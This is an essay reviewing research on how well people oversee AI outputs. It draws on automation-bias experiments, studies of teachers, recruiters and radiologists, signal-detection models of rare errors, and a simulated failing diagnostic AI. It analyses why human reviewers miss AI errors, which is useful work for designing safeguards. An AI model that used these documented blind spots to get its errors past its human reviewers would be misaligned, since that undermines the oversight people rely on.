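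But people seem to object mainly to losing control. In a follow-up experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to estimate how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

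A human in the loop can overrule the model, so she resembles the participants who could change its forecasts. Most of those participants were happy to use the model, and they changed its forecasts less than they were allowed to. People who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could overrule 10 forecasts overruled all 10. Aversion to algorithms may explain why a firm refuses to buy a forecasting program, but it is a weaker reason to expect a reviewer to catch the program's errors.

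Reviewers can also reject more outputs without being better at telling which ones are wrong. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a distrustful reviewer rejects half of its outputs at random, she will stop about five of its ten errors and throw out about 45 correct outputs. She accepts a much smaller share of the wrong outputs than most laboratory participants do, but only because she rejects so many outputs overall. Tests could therefore exaggerate how much professionals defer to AI without underestimating how well they oversee it.

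People might trust AI less when more is at stake. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it and are more receptive to AI when little is at stake. This would make low-stakes online experiments a poor guide to serious decisions. However, the finding is about consumers, and a preference for human advice matters less for a reviewer whose employer gives her only the AI's output. The drone experiment is also evidence against the idea, since people there deferred even though the stakes were grave.

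### Professionals who still follow bad advice

Researchers studying cockpit automation were asking these questions long before language models existed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It followed a script and was not AI in the modern sense. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

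Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

These students underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can underrate a system and still follow its mistakes, perhaps because checking takes attention they are using for something else. This is a problem for the argument that scepticism will protect professionals from doing so.

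Professional pilots have far more training than these students and far more to lose from an error in the air, but they still made such errors in simulators. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested whether making pilots accountable would have the same benefit, and found no significant effect.

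One explanation is that careful people both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Another is that pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, and an experimenter can't add much. If so, holding people accountable might help those who feel less responsible to begin with. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, credits a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with showing that accountability improves performance, but notes that there is little research on the subject.

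The largest test of professionals here is in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times each. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

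About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers had trained both machine-learning models on the earlier results. They told participants which AI they were using, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

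The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very readily. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

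This result supports the claim that laboratory tests with crowd workers exaggerate deference, but it is bad news for human oversight. Without AI, participants tended to favour women, but the generic AI's small influence was enough to make them favour men. The warning did not make participants resist the discriminatory grades more than the fair ones, and participants with either AI overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants.

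The study does not give a wrong-advice acceptance rate, because the generic AI's grades were not wrong in the way a rigged calculator's answers are. In the researchers' checks, the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair AI (about 91% accuracy against 85%). A participant therefore had reason to reject its grades if she cared about equal treatment, but not if she cared only about her payment.

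Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that real accountability might not have helped. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. A reviewer who has to answer for speed or profit may check those carefully and let a discriminatory recommendation through. Accountability should improve oversight only if the reviewer has to answer for the kind of error the safeguard is supposed to catch.

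### How far the rates might fall

Pay and feedback together reduced deference by 22 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's experiment, the largest measured reduction from higher stakes. Expertise reduced it by about ten percentage points in the comparison between tutors and online workers. Nobody has tested whether these two effects add up. If they did, an 80% laboratory rate would fall to about 48% for an expert who also had pay and feedback. The laboratory figure would then seriously exaggerate deference, but the expert would still accept almost half of the errors. The evidence does not support even a rough figure for the effect of accountability. It may help some people a good deal, but telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference.

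Knowledge of the case could matter more than any of these, and the experiments with professionals hardly tested it. The recruiters and bankers saw only six characteristics of each applicant. Several said that in real work they would rely on their own impression of the person, and they doubted that an AI could grade an interview. A fair test would let half the recruiters meet the applicants before seeing the AI's grades, and would count both the bad and the good recommendations they rejected. Counting the good ones is necessary because a recruiter who has met an applicant also has more opportunity to favour people like herself.

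## The case that no single rate carries over

The last two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether deference is higher or lower at work than in the laboratory, but both require deference to be a single quantity that can be compared across the two settings. On a third view, there is no such quantity, because how often someone accepts a wrong output depends on the task, the wording, the kind of error and how researchers measure acceptance. A laboratory rate of 40% would then describe only one group of people facing one set of errors, and there would be no general answer to whether the "real" rate is higher or lower.

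On this view, the setting changes everyone's behaviour so much that a rate of deference measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, even if some people are more trusting than others everywhere. The best evidence would be experiments in which changing one feature of a test, and nothing else, greatly changes or reverses deference.

### The direction of the error

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied whether a wrong grade was too harsh or too lenient. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a vignette, a short written scenario in which participants say what they would do. Each teacher saw one student's five answers in the teacher's own subject, each marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right,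 so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers chose the grade of 5 themselves but told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given it and the rest that an AI had.

The teachers then entered their own grade. Anyone who left the 5 alone was three points from the fair grade. The averages were:

| Grade of 5 was | Points from fair grade, "colleague" | Points from fair grade, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
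|---|---|---|---|
| too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. The paper puts the increase at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The AI label made no clear difference for lenient errors.

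The contrast between harsh and lenient errors is less certain than the effect on harsh ones. The interval for lenient errors includes +0.30, the estimate for harsh errors. A rough calculation that treats the two intervals as independent would not show a significant difference between the effects, but Goulas and colleagues report finding one when they analyzed all the teachers together.

Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the 5 was too lenient than when it was too harsh, regardless of who had supposedly given it. A headmaster who read only that the AI label does no harm with lenient grades might miss this and conclude that his staff catch those errors well.

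It isn't clear why the label mattered for harsh grades. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for about 73% of the effect, but the teachers gave these ratings after grading the work. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

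Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the grading task in their experiment easy. The list of right and wrong answers nearly determined the fair grade, and each teacher graded only one piece of work. The researchers say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers either rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

### Confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) report that people rejected an AI's accusations of lying, whereas the teachers accepted harsh grades, even though both judgments go against the person being judged. The 373 online participants read short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation and judged whether each was true. A fictitious lie detector gave its verdict first, on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants then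 answered on an identical slider. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

On average, participants placed their own answer about 19 points closer to "true" when the AI called an account a lie, but only about 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. They also moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident. People therefore appear to reject confident accusations.

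But the measure could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a participant's own impression of every account is +14, or fairly believable, and she always answers halfway between that and the AI's verdict. If the AI's verdict is −25, she answers −5.5, which is 19.5 points away. If it is +25, she answers +19.5, which is 5.5 points away. These distances nearly match the experiment's averages, even though she gives every verdict the same weight.

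The AI's confidence has a similar effect on the measure. If the AI's verdict is −45, she answers −15.5, nearly 30 points away. If it is −5, she answers +4.5, less than 10 points away. Measured by distance, she resists the confident accusation more. But if we count only whether she calls the account a lie, she accepts the confident accusation and rejects the weak one. Loconte and colleagues did not record what participants thought before they saw the AI's verdict, so these averages can't show whether the AI's confidence made people discount its verdict or they were already inclined to believe the accounts.

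Participants lost accuracy by departing from the better AI. Given a random pair of one true account and one lie, the 89% model rated the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, while participants who used that model did so 76% of the time. Participants earned nothing for accuracy and did not learn what would happen to someone they accused.

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. The teachers' experiment compared an AI with a colleague, whereas the lie-detection experiment had no human adviser, so its participants might have resisted a person's accusations just as much. Still, nobody could have predicted either result from the other, because a rule that people defer to severe AI judgements fits only the teachers' experiment.

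### Two tests of the same explanations

Researchers often test an AI's explanations with a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the one they care about. In a common version, people predict what the AI will decide. Researchers who use it assume that explanations that help people understand the AI will also help them use it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

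In the proxy task, 183 online workers learned how much fat was on each plate and predicted whether the AI would say the fat exceeded a given share. In the decision task, other workers judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Both tasks used two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

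| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference and trust both reversed between the tasks. Because the decision was yes or no, the last row also gives the rates at which participants accepted wrong advice. They accepted 37% of wrong recommendations when they saw similar plates and 52% when they saw ingredients, the explanation they trusted more.

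A designer relying on the proxy task would have chosen the better explanation here, since people who did the task preferred the similar plates. But this looks like luck, because they predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations, so their performance didn't show that one would help people catch more errors.

The preference changed again when the researchers asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. The group was small and differed from the online workers in other ways, but the result suggests that observing overseers at work might change how carefully they check.

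Buçinca's decision task was still an online experiment on crowd workers. It shows that two laboratory tests of the same explanations can give different results, but not which test better matches a workplace.

### What people say and what they do

Employers may be misled if they ask staff whether they trust an AI too much. In an interview with Dolan (2026), for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says that the teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most did not want to use it. From those answers, an employer would have expected the teachers to correct the AI more than a colleague, but they corrected harsh grades less when the grades came from the AI.

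Forecasters show a similar gap between the advice they say they prefer and the advice they use. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events and offered them advice from different sources. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In a second study, participants preferred a mixture of the two on both subjects. None of these preferences affected how much the advice persuaded them. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

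Those people could not choose their adviser, so their preferences may have had little chance to matter. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people chose their adviser before deciding whether to change a forecast. They tended to choose the mixture of human and algorithmic advice, but those who did revised their forecasts no differently from people who picked another source. When advice carried a charge, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they got it.

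Confusing which forecasts people choose with how far they follow advice can make experiments seem to disagree. Some researchers who asked people to choose between forecasts had found that they preferred algorithmic ones until they received feedback on how forecasts turned out, and then preferred human ones. Others, who measured how far people followed advice, had found the reverse. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2024) had people choose between forecasts in the kind of task the second group used, and the disagreement about feedback disappeared. They also found that the wording of the forecasts' labels influenced people's choices.

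So an employer can use a questionnaire to learn which AI system staff will ask for or complain about, but has to show them wrong outputs to learn which ones they will accept.

### The spread across experiments

The cases so far might be unusual, published because they were surprising. For a broader check, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

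On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but the results varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result of any particular experiment.

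People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combining them also lowered performance on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, while results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

These figures measure performance, not deference. But people who always deferred would have matched the AI's accuracy, so those who were less accurate than the AI must have replaced more right outputs with wrong ones than wrong outputs with right ones.

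Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which overruling the AI reduced accuracy on one task and improved it on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with accepting every AI answer, then, overruling it lost four correct answers per 100 hotel reviews and gained 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task better are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

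Professionals also vary in how much weight they give AI advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The Greek teachers, also professionals, gave a harsh AI grade more weight than a colleague's.

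Attempts to improve reliance have had equally mixed results. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention such as an explanation helped people rely on AI appropriately, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no explicit effect.

All of this variation comes from experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent those used in practice, so workplaces could vary more than the experiments do, or in different ways.

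### Whether "it depends" predicts anything

The view that no single rate carries over may seem useless to someone who has to decide how far to trust a human reviewer. If every result depends on conditions, no result could count against the view. If the teachers had deferred to lenient grades instead of harsh ones, someone would have explained that result too, by saying that teachers like to avoid arguments with parents.

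The objection is fair against explanations that people invent afterwards, but weaker when someone names the conditions in advance and measures them. Vaccaro's results suggest one such prediction. A firm can give its staff and its AI the same sample of old cases and see which does better alone. If the AI does, the firm should expect reviewers who are free to override it to make the results worse than the AI's own.

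Predicting a rate takes more work. An analyst has to measure the acceptance rate for each kind of error separately and then weight these rates by how common each kind is at work:

overall acceptance rate = sum over kinds of error of (share of errors of that kind × acceptance rate for that kind)

Suppose people accept 20% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones. Suppose also that 80% of the errors in a laboratory test are easy, but only 20% of those in a workplace are.

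- laboratory: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 60% = 28%
- workplace: 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 60% = 52%

People in the example behave the same way at work as in the test, and only the mix of errors differs. A researcher who compared only the totals would still conclude that they oversee AI much worse at work. If the test had used mostly hard errors and the workplace had mostly easy ones, the same people would have seemed to improve. The arguments that real oversight is worse and that it is better could therefore each be right about some workplaces.

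As long as the separate rates hold, they also keep the overall rate between 20% and 60%, whatever the mixture of these errors. An employer who knows nothing about the mixture can still ask whether the safeguard would be good enough at 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to the effect of a label. If half of an AI's grading errors were too harsh and half too lenient, the estimates from Greece imply that the AI label would leave grades about 0.10 points further from fair on average. If 90% were too harsh, the figure would be about 0.26 points. An experiment that used equal numbers of harsh and lenient errors and reported only the average might have concluded that the label hardly matters, which would have misled a school with an AI that was usually too harsh.

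### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting requires knowing the mix of easy and hard errors in real work, and an employer who could easily identify the AI's errors would not need a reviewer. The usual remedy is to have someone audit a random sample of outputs, but auditors also miss hard errors. If they found every easy error in the example but only half of the hard ones, they would record two hard errors for each easy one, when the true ratio is four to one. The predicted acceptance rate would then be about 47% instead of 52%. The audit would also understate the total number of errors, which is probably the bigger problem.

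A condition that nobody measured is a bigger problem. Suppose everyone in the laboratory was rested, and fatigue raises acceptance by 15 percentage points for both kinds of error. A tired workforce would accept 67% of errors, but reweighting by difficulty would still predict 52%. The 67% also exceeds the upper limit of 60%, which held only for rested people. A further experiment could measure the effect of fatigue, and the analyst could then add 15 points to the prediction.

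That repair fails if fatigue and difficulty change each other's effect. Suppose instead that tired people still accept 20% of easy errors but accept 90% of hard ones. The workplace rate is then 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 90% = 76%. A researcher who tested fatigue using only easy errors would find no effect, and her prediction would stay at 52%. To discover the problem, she would have to test tired people on hard errors. Testing every combination of five conditions, each present or absent, would take 1,600 participants at 50 for each of the 32 combinations. Ten conditions would make 1,024 combinations.

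Conditions may already be interacting like this in the research on explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to performance on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and suggests that this average combines two opposite patterns. When experiments told participants how their decisions had turned out, explanations were associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the person and the AI alone. Without such feedback, explanations were associated with combinations that did worse than the better of the two. These comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. But if it is, a firm that gives its reviewers explanations and never tells them how their decisions turned out should not expect the average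 result.

An analyst can start by testing the combinations that are common in the workplace and would do the most harm, such as hard-to-spot errors at the end of a shift, and make no prediction for the rest. This yields a few rates, each tied to stated conditions. A safeguard's designer would like more, but a single laboratory figure can't support even these.

Even then, the method assumes that people treat each kind of error the same way when the mix of errors changes. In the example, this means they accept 60% of hard errors whether they meet one a day or one a year. That assumption is doubtful, because people may look less carefully for something they almost never find.

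## Rare errors that are hard to see

In most tests of deference, the AI is often wrong. It was wrong on one in five of the biographies in Zhang's experiment, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and almost all of Marcoccia's film questions. Experimenters need frequent errors because they have only an hour or so with each participant. They also tend to choose errors that participants could find.

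An AI system that a hospital has tested and bought might be wrong on one output in a hundred, and its errors may look much like its correct work. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, laboratory tests with more frequent errors make human oversight look better than it is. But professionals who fear missing an error might check more carefully than volunteers do, in which case the tests could be about right or even underestimate how well people oversee AI at work.

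### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory can be used to predict how the rarity of errors affects people's ability to detect them. Psychologists use it for tasks in which people must pick out something important among things that look similar, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

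Suppose each output looks more or less suspicious to an overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some right outputs look odd. The simplest version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same definition. At d′ = 0, the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. At d′ = 1.5, a wrong output shown beside a right one would look more suspicious to her about 86% of the time.

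She also needs a threshold, which is how suspicious an output has to look before she objects. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms, or objections to right outputs. Moving the threshold does not make her better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A distrustful reviewer who rejects half of an AI's outputs at random catches half of its errors, even though their d′ is 0.

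As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, the best threshold depends on d′, on how common errors are and on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Measured in standard deviations above the average right output, it is:

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(share of outputs right × cost of a false alarm) / (share of outputs wrong × cost of a miss)]

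Some researchers use "hit" and "false alarm" the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice. Both rates cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

### The same overseer at two error rates

Suppose an overseer with d′ = 1.5 sets her threshold to minimize her total number of misses and false alarms. She catches about 43% of errors when 20% of outputs are wrong, but only about 1% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong.

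| | Errors caught | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of outputs wrong, all mistakes equally bad | 43% | 86 of 200 | 38 |
| 1% wrong, all mistakes equally bad | 1% | 0.1 of 10 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 1% wrong, a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 38% | about 4 of 10 | 34 |
| 1% wrong, a miss 100 times as bad | 78% | about 8 of 10 | 226 |

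She can tell right outputs from wrong ones equally well in every row. At a 1% error rate, there are 99 right outputs for every wrong one, so even an output that looks odd is probably right. If she kept the threshold that suited her at 20%, she would still catch 43% of the errors, but only about one in 12 of her objections would be justified. Objecting less readily reduces her total mistakes, but it also means she catches almost none of the errors.

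This supports the view that real oversight is worse than the tests suggest. This overseer's acceptance rate would be 57% in a test with 20% errors and 99% at work, even if she were not tired, hurried or unskilled.

The last two rows support the other side. Rarity lowers the share of errors she catches, but most of that drop disappears if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At about 25 times, she catches the same share as in the test, and beyond that she catches a larger share at work. Fear of the consequences could therefore make up for rarity, but only if her employer tolerates the false alarms. In the third row, nine out of ten of her objections are mistaken. A manager who complains about each mistaken objection makes false alarms worse for her, which raises her threshold again.

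The table also points to a more definite version of the view that no single rate carries over. One person with the same d′ throughout has four different acceptance rates, so researchers who want to predict her behaviour elsewhere should measure her d′ and work out the rate from the conditions there. To do this, they need to report how often people accept correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

Higher stakes raise the share of errors an overseer should catch by much less when the errors are hard to see. The rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers correspond to a d′ of only about 0.6. If 1% of outputs are wrong, making a miss 20 times as bad raises the share of errors an overseer with that sensitivity should catch only to about 1%. To catch many more, she would have to reject so many right outputs that the harm would outweigh the benefit.

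### Cancers that radiologists missed at work

All of this assumes that people choose the best threshold and that their sensitivity stays the same as errors become rare. Psychologists have tested both assumptions in visual search, where people look for a target among other items. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this work, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% of displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

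Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, directly compared the laboratory with real work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

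The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

Few studies test the same professionals on the same material in both settings. In this one, the radiologists performed clearly worse in real work, even though they believed that real patients were waiting for the result. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that stakes make up for rarity. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They could not avoid this, because clinic staff would notice if many more cases were cancers, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

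Yet the radiologists did far better than the overseer who minds every mistake equally. A rough calculation from the published rates, using the simple bell-curve model, suggests that they raised their threshold by only about 0.2 standard deviations at work. An ideal reader who weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both settings would have raised it by more than 2.5. In the laboratory, the radiologists behaved as if missing a cancer were about twice as bad as a false alarm, and at work as if it were about 80 times as bad. Perhaps real patients made them more afraid of a miss, which offset most of the effect of rarity. Or perhaps people adjust to rarity only a little, whatever the stakes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for an office worker who checks AI-written invoices and has little fear of missing an error.

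By the same calculation, d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 at work. With only 50 cancers, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether the radiologists also became worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell displays with a target from those without, changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The shift in willingness to report a target did not differ reliably between novices and professionals. The true shift may be smaller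 than the average suggests, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. People seldom get such prompt feedback outside the laboratory. In an experiment on road hazards by Song and Wolfe, rarity had its usual effect only with feedback, and in some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a category as it grew rarer. Laboratory studies of rare targets may therefore exaggerate the effect of rarity at work, while ordinary tests of AI advice leave it out because their errors are frequent. But the mammography result suggests that a lack of prompt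 feedback doesn't fully prevent the effect, because radiologists who read screening images in batches don't get immediate feedback either.

The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people readier to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity any more than having two people read each mammogram.

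### The cost of checking

A radiologist can see everything she needs by looking at the image for longer, but someone who oversees an AI's summary of a contract may have to open the contract, find the clause and read it. The time and effort needed to check an output make the problem of rare errors worse, and the simple model omits this effect.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches four out of five errors. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the overseer finds an error every 31 minutes on average. If 1% are wrong, she finds one every 10 hours and 25 minutes. Few employers would pay for that much checking, and few people would keep it up. She will probably start to glance at outputs instead of checking them, which also lowers her sensitivity (d′), because it depends on what she has looked at. Visual search has a milder version of this problem. Caruso and colleagues describe one leading account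 in which people have two thresholds, one for calling something a target and another for giving up the search.

The finding that the rarity of errors doesn't change people's sensitivity to them comes from tasks in which looking at the evidence took little effort, so it may not apply to work in which the evidence is off the screen.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research on how the difficulty of checking relates to automation bias. Many researchers had thought the bias arises when people do several tasks at once, such as steering an aircraft while watching gauges. Lyell and Coiera also found it among people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the automated advice was hard to check. They suggest that designers reduce the mental load of the decision. The evidence was patchy, since few of the studies reported whether the bias was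 statistically significant compared with a control group.

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is evidence against the idea. Participants used software that warned them about unsafe prescriptions. They missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no warning and acted on warnings that were wrong, but making the task more complex or interrupting them had no effect on either kind of error. This may be because a complex case does not necessarily take more effort to check. Looking up a drug in a reference book takes about as long whether the patient has two conditions or six. If that is the explanation, experimenters should vary the effort of the check itself, for example by putting the reference one click away or ten.

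In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about narrower approaches, such as looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

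Narrowing what an overseer checks works only if the errors are in the part she checks. Someone who checks only the answers that an AI marks as uncertain will never see its confident mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are, so some of the responsibility falls on the system's designer. A link from each statement to its source would make checking easier. An explanation might also help, if it gives the overseer something she can test.

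### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI can also fail suddenly after a long period of rare errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with recordings of heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Between October 2023 and May 2024 they recruited 48 people, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. The researchers said that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

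In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted 42% of its outputs there. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants.

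When the researchers asked for comments afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When they asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

A physician who is right on 80% of recordings by herself, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten recordings and on eight of the last ten. Anyone who kept count would have noticed the increase, but participants had to judge one recording at a time without a tally. A hospital's computer could easily keep one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow a system across many patients, may be better placed to detect such a failure than a doctor with a patient in front of her.

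Half of the participants recorded their own classification before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's recommendation first. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this gap, taken alone, could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that deciding first did not help than that it did harm.

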